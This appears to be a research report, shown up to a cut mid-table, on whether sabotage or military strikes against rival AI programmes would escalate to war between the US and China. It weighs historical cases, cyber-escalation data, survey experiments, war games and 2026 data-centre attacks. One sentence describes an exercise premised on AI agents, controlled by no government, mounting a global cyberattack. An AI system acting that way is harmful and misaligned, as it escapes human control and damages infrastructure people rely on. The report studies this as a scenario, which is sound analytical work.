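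India and Pakistan observed several limits even in their 2025 conflict. No piloted aircraft is known to have crossed the border, the two navies did not fight, and neither army tried to seize ground. Both countries also kept their 1988 promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, but that promise did not cover air bases such as Nur Khan, which may have nuclear-capable aircraft or missiles on site or nearby. A US-China agreement not to attack AI data centres could have a similar gap if it left out the power stations and networks that the centres depend on.

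The governments of India and Pakistan both came out of the 2025 crisis believing they had won. Modi announced that India would strike again after any terrorist attack and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". Pakistan maintained that its deterrent had worked. One of the people McClafferty interviewed said that the next confrontation "will not start from zero" but from where the last one ended. A strike on an AI programme that stayed limited could have the same effect, because the attacker would think it safe to start the next confrontation at the level of force already reached.

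### Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers

Ukraine has attacked Russian territory many times since Russia invaded it in 2022. In August 2024 its army seized part of the Kursk region, and Russia responded with conventional forces. The best test of nuclear deterrence among these attacks was Operation Spider's Web on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine hit bombers at several air bases with drones its agents had smuggled into Russia.

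Russia had long warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an attack would disrupt the country's ability to retaliate, or if conventional aggression critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

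Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Analysts at Jane's confirmed at least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged, according to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*. *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) puts the loss of heavy strategic bombers at seven or more and notes that Russia builds only one a year.

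Moscow called the attack terrorism. According to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, it responded with a conventional attack on Kyiv using 400 drones and 40 missiles, and made no new nuclear threats. Mark Massa, writing for the Atlantic Council days after the operation, concluded that analysts exaggerate the risk of nuclear war from conventional attacks on nuclear forces. He made an exception for attacks that threaten a large part of a country's arsenal.

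Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine destroyed some of its nuclear bombers, which is strong evidence of restraint. Ukraine had publicly hit weapons that Russia had specifically warned others not to touch, and had humiliated a government that treats its nuclear forces as a symbol of national greatness. An AI data centre is a less sensitive target than a nuclear bomber, so a great power might also tolerate the loss of a data centre without using nuclear weapons.

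But Russia's ability to retaliate was never in danger. Bombers make up only 12–13% of its nuclear delivery vehicles, according to Starchak, and it had between 60 and 73 strategic bombers before the attack. Seven bombers would be little more than 1% of its delivery vehicles. Even if all 22 aircraft on the Jane's list had been strategic bombers, the loss would have been below 5%. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, said in Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that bombers would play "at best a supporting role" in a retaliatory strike.

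Russia and Ukraine were also already at war. Russia had been bombing Kyiv for three years, so it could retaliate by bombing more heavily, without taking a new kind of military action. If China destroyed an American data centre in peacetime, the United States could not fire even one missile in reply without starting open combat with China.

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and it is less clear how this affects the comparison with the United States and China. Russia had no reason to rush its response, because it did not have to fear that a disarming nuclear strike would come next. The United States or China would have that fear. But Russia held back even though Ukraine could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The United States and China would have more reason to hold back, because each could destroy the other's cities.

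The war in Ukraine probably came closest to nuclear use when Russia faced a serious defeat. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, Putin evidently came close to using a tactical nuclear weapon in the first year of the war, when Russian troops faced a rout. Advice from his generals and pressure from China and India seem to have prevented it. The danger was much lower in June 2025, when Russia lost some bombers it could do without. The effect of a strike on an AI programme would likewise depend on what the target thought it had lost. A government that saw AI as one industry among many might react as Russia did in 2025, but one that expected permanent subjection might be closer to Putin's position in 2022.

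Russia and NATO have meanwhile avoided attacking each other directly. NATO countries increased their military aid to Ukraine in careful steps, and Russia attacked weapons shipments only after they had entered Ukraine. This is the nearest parallel to relations between the United States and China, but it doesn't show what would follow a direct strike.

### Whether mutual deterrence makes limited attacks safer

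In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that nuclear weapons could prevent the largest wars while making minor ones more likely, an idea that became known as the stability-instability paradox. If two states can destroy each other, neither will want to start a nuclear war. Each may then feel safe making small attacks, because it expects the other side's fear of nuclear war to keep the reply small too.

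The economist Thomas Schelling emphasised the risk of escalation that leaders cannot fully control. A threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe, since it would be suicidal, but a leader can credibly threaten a step that might lead to one through an accident, a misread signal or an officer acting without orders. On this view, a limited attack puts pressure on the enemy partly because it might escalate, and the side willing to bear more risk prevails.

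McClafferty uses a classification by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, which sorts nuclear crises by how much either side would gain from using nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot fully control escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Little to gain from using nuclear weapons first | Stability-instability | Brinkmanship, as Schelling described it |
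| Much to gain from using nuclear weapons first | Staircase, in which leaders escalate by deliberate steps | Firestorm, the most dangerous kind |

She places the May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan mainly in the stability-instability category, because both sides escalated deliberately and thought they could stop. But she also sees signs of brinkmanship, and thinks future crises between the two countries may involve more of it. Many Pakistani experts reject the idea that nuclear weapons leave room for limited war, since Pakistan's policy is to threaten nuclear use early enough to prevent one. If India thinks a limited war is possible and Pakistan does not, India could cross Pakistan's nuclear threshold without knowing it.

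The outcomes alone are not enough to decide between Snyder and Schelling because, as with the strikes on nuclear programmes, there are too few cases. Three crises without nuclear use cannot rule out a risk as high as 63% in each. Nobody thinks the risk was that high, but the low estimates come from what is known about the leaders' decisions, not from these three outcomes.

The known facts about those decisions partly support both. In 2025 the two governments chose their targets with care, as the paradox predicts. But the crisis ended when it did partly because American officials feared it would get out of control. The Foreign Affairs essay observes that in South Asia the fear of nuclear war has helped to end conventional fighting quickly, though it has not prevented such fighting. If so, attacks have stayed limited partly because people did not assume they would.

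Confidence that limited attacks are safe can increase the total danger by making leaders willing to risk more crises. Suppose each crisis carries a 2% risk of nuclear war, and fear limits leaders to one crisis a decade. If better control cuts the risk per crisis to 1% but leaders then risk three crises a decade, the risk per decade rises from 2% to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but the same problem applies to MAIM, whose supporters want governments to regard sabotage of AI projects as normal.

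### Confidence in surviving nuclear forces

How much a state would gain from using nuclear weapons first depends largely on whether its forces could survive an attack and retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) studies the use of AI in nuclear forces, setting AGI aside, and argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed.

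AI could weaken that confidence by helping a rival track mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that tracking would be enough. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and following submarines would take enormous numbers of sensors and much better batteries. This agrees with Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI.

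But Horowitz also warns that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first. A military that overrated its AI surveillance might take more risks in a crisis. If its rival feared losing a conventional war before its leaders had time to decide anything, it might plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or let local commanders launch them.

If this reasoning applies to a strike on an AI programme, it matters which side attacks. If China, which has the smaller nuclear arsenal, disabled the leading American project, the United States would lose data centres, but its submarines would be as safe as before, so it could wait before responding. If the United States disabled China's project instead, China might conclude that it could not keep up with American surveillance and missile defence. It would then have more reason to put its nuclear forces on higher alert, which would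 make an accident more likely.

### How much a US–China case would have in common

The United States and China would share the fear of nuclear war that helped to stop all three crises in South Asia, and both have many options for a limited response. But they would also face the problem that Nur Khan posed. If a data centre has several uses, the victim of an attack on it may not be able to tell which use the attacker meant to disrupt.

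The United States and China would lack a mediator. The United States pressed India or Pakistan, or both, in all three crises, and China and India seem to have restrained Russia in 2022. No country has comparable influence over both Washington and Beijing. Direct communication between the two is also less dependable. India and Pakistan used their military hotline throughout the 2025 crisis, whereas China refused a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, just after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

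Distance would make it harder for China to reply in kind to an American strike. India and Pakistan could hit similar targets across a common border, but China has few conventional weapons that can reach the continental United States. If it wanted to answer a missile strike with missiles, it might attack American bases in Japan or on Guam. Its first reply would then spread the conflict to new territory, which is called horizontal escalation, and could bring Japan into the war.

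The attacks on India, Pakistan and Russia also did little to change the long-term balance of power. India struck to punish Pakistan for terrorism, and Ukraine was trying to weaken an invader. When the fighting stopped in May 2025, neither India nor Pakistan had lost anything it thought would decide its future. A ceasefire after a preventive strike on an AI programme would leave the main dispute unsettled unless the two sides also agreed on what each could build.

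Each crisis in South Asia since 2019 has also ended with both governments telling their own people that they had won. A government that had just lost its best data centres would find it difficult to claim victory. Its most convincing claim would be that its models and researchers had survived and that the work was continuing. This might calm the public enough for the government to avoid retaliating, but the attacker would also hear that its strike had failed.

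## Cyber and covert sabotage: the record and the experiments

Many analysts expect an attack on an AI programme to begin with hacking or other covert sabotage, the lowest steps on MAIM's ladder of means. One reason is that a government that loses a data centre to missiles must explain the loss to its public. If hackers ruin a training run instead, the public may never hear about it, and the government may take months to work out that anyone attacked. No state is known to have gone to war over a cyberattack. But most past cyberattacks did little lasting damage, and stopping a rival's leading AI project would require much more.

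### Stuxnet and Iran's reply

In 2009 and early 2010, the Stuxnet worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts, including Healey and Jervis (2020), attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither country has officially admitted making it.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. Others doubted this, because Iran was producing enriched uranium faster at the end of 2010 than a year earlier.

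A security company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010 while investigating a fault on a customer's computers in Iran, and researchers in several countries took months to work out its purpose. In November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. By then Iran had replaced most of the broken machines, so it had no attack in progress to stop. As far as anyone knows, it also had no deaths to avenge.

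Iran never responded with armed force, but hackers working for it attacked American banks. American prosecutors, who charged seven Iranians in 2016, said the campaign flooded the websites of 46 companies with traffic between late 2011 and mid-2013. American officials also blamed Iran for malware that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, in August 2012. That attack did not stop oil production.

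It is uncertain how far Iran meant these attacks as revenge for Stuxnet. A leaked US National Security Agency document describes the attacks on banks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. But new sanctions had also just hit Iran's banks and oil exports, and in April 2012 a cyberattack had damaged computers in its own oil industry. Iran was also building up its cyber forces, and in 2012 Ali Khamenei set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace to direct policy. Iran is now among the few countries with strong offensive cyber capabilities, according to *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026).

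The covert campaign against Iran also included the assassination of four Iranian scientists, most of them linked to the nuclear programme, between January 2010 and January 2012. Iran blamed Israel. In February 2012 a bomb stuck to an Israeli embassy car in New Delhi wounded a diplomat's wife, and police in Georgia found a similar device on another Israeli embassy car. Iran denied involvement, but Israel saw the bombs as Iranian retaliation. If Israel was right, Iran responded in kind to both the hacking and the killings, and kept both responses deniable.

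Later sabotage led Iran to speed up its programme. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time. After the 2025 strikes, inspectors worried about a missing stock of uranium enriched to that level.

Stuxnet was followed by neither war nor a stable outcome. Iran rebuilt within about a year, the exchange of cyberattacks spread to banks and an oil company in another country, and the sabotage continued for more than a decade. MIRI's tabletop exercises also tend to settle into lasting sabotage.

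### The wider record of cyber incidents

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness compiled one of the first systematic datasets of cyber incidents between rival states, covering 2001 to 2011. It contains 110 incidents, most of them minor. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of active rivals (about 16%) had used cyber operations against each other.

None of the 110 incidents seems to have led to an armed reply. If that is right, the calculation applied earlier to strikes on nuclear programmes gives an upper limit of about 3% for the rate of armed retaliation, far lower than the nuclear cases allow. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the dataset, few of which did serious physical damage. The dataset also leaves out attacks and replies that governments kept secret.

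Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen reached a similar conclusion from later data in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, a 2019 Cato Institute paper. They found that cyber operations had not been escalatory and that few had drawn any response in cyberspace. The operations also rarely forced an opponent to change course. If most attacks did too little harm to change a government's policy, it is less surprising that few provoked it to fight.

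Governments have sometimes used cyberattacks in place of force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States attacked Iranian computer systems instead. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, describe cyber operations as an "offramp" from a crisis. When they asked people to choose from a range of responses to an invented military crisis, those who chose cyber operations were more often trying to calm the conflict than to intensify it.

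A cyberattack can, however, draw an armed response. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas was using for a cyberattack. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the bombing did not start a conflict.

Lonergan and Lonergan, in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, explain why this is rare. Secrecy and deniability reduce the pressure on the victim to respond at once, which leaves time for calmer judgment. A government that wants to retaliate in cyberspace must often spend months gaining access to a suitable target, and its attack may then do little damage. It may also prefer to keep using that access for spying, since a destructive attack would reveal it. Lonergan and Lonergan make an exception for operations that threaten nuclear command systems, where a misunderstanding could be disastrous.

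Writing for the Atlantic Council, Erica Lonergan recalls that most officials and academics used to assume that cyber operations were dangerously escalatory. War games, statistics, surveys and case studies have since provided little support for that assumption.

Healey and Jervis are more pessimistic. In their view, cyber aggression has ratcheted up over two decades. Iran attacked American banks, North Korea disrupted British hospitals with the WannaCry malware, and Russia cut off electricity in Ukraine in winter and then released NotPetya, which spread worldwide. They argue that cyber operations may relieve pressure when relations are fairly calm but make a serious crisis worse.

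Both accounts could be right, because each attack might draw no stronger reply even as attackers come to see more destructive attacks as normal. The limits on Indian and Pakistani strikes loosened in a similar way between 1999 and 2025. Sabotage of AI projects could follow the same pattern, especially if early attacks caused only short delays.

### Why both sides may protect a secret

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that enemies sometimes cooperate to keep a conflict hidden. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew fighters against American aircraft. American intelligence knew, partly because it heard them speaking Russian over the radio, but the US government kept quiet because it feared that the public would demand a wider war if people learned that Soviet and American airmen were killing each other. The Soviet government hid its part for similar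 reasons.

Carson argues that a covert attack can help limit a war even when the victim's government knows who did it, as long as its public and allies do not, because they create much of the pressure to retaliate. Israel's silence after bombing Syria's reactor in 2007 may have worked this way.

Both governments must want to avoid a wider war and be able to keep the sabotage secret. The United States and China would probably meet the first condition, because both fear nuclear war. Secrecy would be harder. Private companies exposed Stuxnet, and private companies run most of the leading American AI projects. Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it important to investors, though the attorney general can delay the disclosure temporarily for reasons of national security.

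The Chinese government has more control than the American government over what its companies and newspapers publish, so it could more easily hide an attack by the other side. In either country, a spoiled training run would be easier to conceal than a burnt building. The developer could blame faulty chips or a software error, and might at first believe this itself.

### What surveys show about the firebreak

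Researchers can use experiments to compare cyberattacks with physical attacks that do the same damage, which they cannot do with the historical record. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe one such experiment in Good Authority, a political science publication. They gave almost 1,100 Americans descriptions of an attack on critical US infrastructure, varying the damage and the means of attack. The table shows how many people supported retaliatory air strikes when the attack had killed thousands.

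| Means of attack | Support for air strikes |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42% |
| Conventional | 55% |
| Nuclear | 62% |

Support for retaliatory air strikes was 13 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack, but two in five respondents still favoured them. Kreps and Schneider suggest that respondents may have struggled to imagine a cyberattack that killed thousands, since none ever had. If so, a real one could remove much of the difference. The Washington Post reports that many people in their surveys would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike, often because they feared that the United States would suffer more in a long cyberwar.

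An attack on an AI project would probably kill few people, so it matters how much public support for retaliation depends on deaths. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel invented television news reports of digital and conventional terrorist attacks. Cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation only when they killed people, and anger explained this support better than fear did. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) cites earlier work in which the public preferred restraint after foreign interference in elections.

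This would reassure an attacker who avoided casualties, but economic damage can also lead people to support retaliation. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, asked Americans to judge cyberattacks that differed in several respects at once. People preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, but supported harsher responses as the damage and deaths increased. According to a summary of the research in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), economic damage in the billions of dollars raised support for retaliation as much as several deaths did. The summary quotes the researchers' conclusion that there is "no bright line" between severe attacks and milder ones.

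Losing a leading AI project could easily cost billions of dollars, and a government might value its lost lead far more than the equipment. On this evidence, public support for retaliation would grow steadily with the success of the sabotage, and nobody could say in advance how much damage an attacker could do without provoking retaliation.

Because surveys of the public do not show what officials would do, Sukin and Hedgecock tested 735 cadets at the US Military Academy, most of whom will become army officers. The cadets read about an attack on American forces in Somalia that killed four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. They were randomly told that it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and that the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. They then chose among military action against the group or a state,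 a cyber operation, sanctions, and no response.

Deniable attacks made the cadets more likely to escalate, but the responses they chose were milder overall. The higher rate of escalation is partly due to how Sukin and Hedgecock define it, as a reply more open than the original attack. An armed attack by the Iranian army was already as open as possible, so a reply could match it but not exceed it. After a cyberattack, any armed reply counted as escalation. The result still contradicts the idea that a dispute that starts with hacking will always stay limited to hacking. It is also consistent with the view that a deniable attack is less likely than an open one to bring a severe response.

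Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish deniability from uncertainty. In 2019 Iran denied attacking Saudi oil facilities, despite video evidence against it. A victim can be sure who attacked it and still use the denial as a reason not to retaliate.

### A war game on nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams to study what happens when a cyber weapon threatens something a state regards as vital. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario the neighbour provoked an uprising and claimed the region. In the second it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

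Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a time. Others learned that the neighbour had the same weapon to use against them. For the remaining teams, either both sides had the weapon or neither did.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the first scenario | Used the cyber weapon in the second | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
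| Weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

None of the teams with only the weakness used nuclear weapons. Many of their players said the weakness made them more cautious, since they doubted that their own weapons would work. Many strategists would have expected these teams to be the most dangerous, because they might lose their nuclear weapons if they waited, but the teams that could disable the enemy's nuclear forces took the greatest risks. Nineteen teams planned to combine the cyber weapon with other attacks on those forces, such as air strikes or special operations.

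The difference in nuclear use is unlikely to be due to chance. About nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyber weapon. Roughly half of all teams had it, so if it made no difference, the probability of this result would be about one in 500. The difference in nuclear alerts in the first scenario is much less certain, because a gap of about 12 percentage points could easily arise by chance with this number of teams.

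Players were also too confident in cyber weapons. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon still planned an attack on the enemy's nuclear command. Many chose cyberattack because they thought it was covert and less escalatory than the alternatives. Believing that sabotage is safe can therefore encourage a government to use it against the most sensitive targets.

Fear of losing the chance to attack can encourage this too. Schneider and colleagues refer to Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay's "cyber commitment problem". A state with secret access to an enemy's network may lose it as soon as the enemy updates its software, so it is under pressure to use that access quickly, perhaps with other military action. An intelligence service with access to a rival AI laboratory would face the same pressure and might attack earlier than it otherwise would.

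The weakness also led some teams to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch. These steps made a disarming attack less useful but an accidental war more likely.

The game cannot predict the odds in a real crisis. No live opponent responded to the teams' moves, and only about 15% of players described themselves as cyber experts. The designers also made the cyber weapon far more powerful than a real one would probably be. That matters less for judging a strike on an AI programme, where the question is what happens when sabotage works.

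With AI models in place of human players, researchers could run such games thousands of times at little cost. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found systematic differences in how several models behaved in simulated nuclear crises. It argues that such simulations could become a powerful tool once researchers know where the models reason like human strategists and where they don't. Until then, results from many runs with one model may reflect that model's tendencies more than how leaders in Washington or Beijing would act.

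### Whether the firebreak would hold for AI

Writers on cyber escalation have often reasoned from Pearl Harbor or the attacks of September 2001. A researcher interviewed in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) calls such analogies irresponsible and recommends reasoning from the large record of actual cyber operations. This is good advice for most questions, but the record has a gap that matters for an attack on an AI programme. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that no one has yet seen cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed countries of similar strength.

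The damage would also differ from that of past cyberattacks. According to a summary in War on the Rocks, researchers attribute the lack of escalation partly to features of cyber capabilities that limit their impact. Most past victims recovered. Iran replaced its centrifuges, the banks restored their websites and Saudi Aramco replaced its computers. A state that lost its leading AI project just before a decisive advance might believe it could never catch up.

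Cyber sabotage could therefore provoke armed retaliation if it succeeded. An attack that delayed a laboratory by a few weeks would probably not do so, but it would also achieve very little. An attack that put the project out of the race would give the victim a motive to retaliate that Iran never had after Stuxnet. The common expectation that cyber sabotage is safe comes from attacks that caused only minor delays.

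An attacker might try to avoid this by causing many small delays instead of one large one. The victim would probably notice the pattern eventually and then judge the campaign by its total effect. It would also improve its defences after each attack, so the attacker would need more force to cause the same delay. If Abecassis is right that hacking can only delay a project, digital sabotage of AI could remain fairly safe but of little use.

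Even an intruder who damaged nothing could cause alarm. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) examines how hard it is to distinguish spying from preparation for an attack, because both begin with the same kind of intrusion. A laboratory that found Chinese hackers in its network might not know whether they had come to copy a model or to destroy it. Its government might tolerate the intrusion in a calm year but assume the hackers were preparing sabotage if it happened during a crisis over Taiwan.

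The consequences would be more serious if the network also served the armed forces. Acton (2020) warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that someone was attacking its deterrent. This could happen if it mistook spying for an attack, if malware spread into its nuclear systems by accident, or if it blamed an enemy for a third party's actions. Attackers could reduce these risks by avoiding computing sites with military users, if they knew which sites those were.

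### Whether doubt about the attacker would prevent retaliation

Supporters of covert sabotage can reply that even a disastrous attack would leave the victim unsure whom to punish. A report carried by the Republic of Agora (2025) describes crisis games, with scenarios involving China and Russia, in which participants held back from quick retaliation because they did not know who had attacked. One said that they wanted to punish the attacker without escalating, but were "not sure who to impose costs against". AI may increase such doubts. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that it is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

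Doubt gives the victim time, but it may not be enough to prevent retaliation. In the same games, the severity of the attack led some participants to act without full confidence about who was responsible. This can be reasonable. Suppose a government would gain B by punishing the right country and lose M by punishing the wrong one. If c is its confidence that it has identified the attacker, it retaliates when

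c > M ÷ (B + M)

With M = 40 and B = 10, the government needs to be more than 80% sure who attacked it before it acts. If a more serious attack raises B to 40, that threshold falls to 50%. These values are invented, but they show why successful sabotage would weaken the protection of anonymity. A government that feared another attack before the investigation ended might act on even less evidence.

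Anonymity also protects an attacker best when many countries have a motive, and only a few would gain much from stopping the leader of an AI race. If someone sabotaged the leading American AI project, officials would suspect China at once, even if the forensic evidence were poor. Chinese officials would likewise suspect the United States after an attack on their leading project.

The obvious suspect might be innocent, since a third country could want to slow both leaders, and a criminal group or a disgruntled employee could also do serious damage. Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI could spread deception on a large scale, including by third parties, and make it easier for governments to miscalculate in a crisis. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants acting as the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by AI agents that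 no government controlled. They found they needed to establish who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response.

Escalation could be harder to stop if a reprisal hit the wrong government. A government that had sabotaged its rival would understand why the rival was hitting back, and might accept one blow in return. An innocent government would see the reprisal as an unprovoked attack and any explanation as a pretext.

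## Attacks on data centres in 2026 and how long a strike would delay an AI programme

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked commercial data centres and gave reasons for doing so. A government that loses a data centre to drones knows at once that it was attacked, and usually knows by whom. The 2026 attacks are evidence of how much a strike can destroy, how fast the owner recovers and how the victim responds, and they help in estimating how long a strike would delay an AI programme. If the delay is only a few months, the target has good reason to rebuild and the attacker has good reason to strike again.

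### Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the second day of its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the attacks damaged the buildings, cut their power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars write for the Modern War Institute at West Point that banks and payment platforms lost digital services.

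The sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). That month AWS concluded that it could not restore the data and computing resources held only at two of the three sites. But most customers were working again because they had restored backups or copied data to other regions, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reported.

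Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly blames Washington, accusing it of treating investment in the centres as a "loyalty test" and then also using them for military purposes.

No response can be clearly linked to these attacks alone, because Iran was also hitting many other targets in the same countries.

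About a month later, an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets. In October, its security chief warned that Iran would target data centres and undersea cables if the fighting resumed. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports a further threat against American AI infrastructure, which Iran claimed could cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression. Iran can hurt the American economy from a distance by attacking American data centres in the Gulf.

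### Russia and Ukraine

In late September 2026 Russia attacked several data centres in Kyiv. The company United DC said a strike on 23 September had destroyed its site, and a Ukrainian ministry reported internet problems in about 100,000 households that day, according to EconoTimes' *Drone Strikes Shut Two Yandex Data Centers, Disrupt Payments in Russia* (2026). On 25 September Russia damaged a Datagroup centre, but the company kept all its services running from backup sites. A Cosmonova centre had to shut down the next day, and several television channels lost their broadcasts.

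Russia's Defence Ministry said it was striking data centres because they processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. A day later it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox" (Meduza, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*, 2026).

Ukraine responded about two weeks after the strike on United DC by attacking Russian data centres. It hit three belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, on 8, 9 and 11 October. On 14 October it hit one that Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, was building at Balakovo, and on 18 October it hit one in St Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte. According to *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026), Kyiv called the strikes on Yandex retaliation for Russian attacks on similar targets.

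Ukraine's strikes caused more disruption than Russia's. Yandex halted all work at two of its sites and some at the third. People across Russia had trouble making payments and ordering taxis, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) suggests the effects differed because Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied countries, while Russia requires companies to keep all data in the country.

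The damage at Balakovo mattered less in the short run. Sberbank said all its services were working normally, and the building was not due to house the bank's new supercomputer, expected to be Russia's largest, until 2027. The attack on the city killed one person and damaged several residential buildings, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026).

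Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by 29 October, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). By 10 November its engineers had recovered 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud. The other 2.84% was permanently lost because those customers had kept no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that experts expected replacing the damaged equipment to take longer, about six months. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year but kept its investment plans.

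*Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia struck more Ukrainian data centres on the night before 11 October. Kommersant's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине* (2026) reports another strike in November, which the Defence Ministry said was meant to disrupt Ukrainian logistics and communications.

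CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports that on 2 December Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro that Russia said processed intelligence and satellite images. Zvezda's *Российские дроны поразили центр обработки данных в Киевской области* (2026) reports that the ministry announced a strike on a data centre at Vyshhorod, near Kyiv, a day later. Russia had begun these attacks before Ukraine's reply, so it is hard to tell whether the later ones were revenge or continued an existing plan.

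### What these attacks cannot show

All the attacks took place during wars already under way, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a peacetime strike on a data centre would lead to war.

None of the attackers was trying to stop a project at the frontier of AI either. The nearest case is Ukraine's October strikes, which the Reuters report in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. But Ukraine said it was retaliating, and Russia is well behind the leaders in AI. Sberbank puts the gap at up to nine months, and a Kremlin-aligned university puts it at three to five years. Neither estimate would give Ukraine reason to fear that Russia was about to win lasting dominance through AI.

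The attacks still suggest that a strike on a data centre may not end after one round. Ukraine responded to Russia's attacks in kind, but this did not stop Russia, and the exchange was in its third month in early December. Each side could keep retaliating in the same way because the other had similar buildings to hit. The United States and China could also hit many of each other's data centres, if they were willing to attack each other's territory.

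### How long the setback would last

Suppose a strike destroys a share f of a programme's computing power, and the rest then grows by a factor g each year. After t years the programme has (1 − f) × g^t times what it had before the strike. It regains its old level when this equals 1, which happens after

t = ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ln(g)

years. If growth continues at its old pace, the programme also stays that far behind its original schedule. At g = 3, losing half the computing power costs about 7.6 months and losing 90% costs about 2.1 years.

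Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A single country's or company's stock may grow faster or slower, so the table gives the delay in months for a range of growth rates. Its first column uses 11%, roughly the share of Russia's data centre capacity at the sites Ukraine hit in October, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

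| Growth factor per year (g) | 11% lost | 50% lost | 90% lost |
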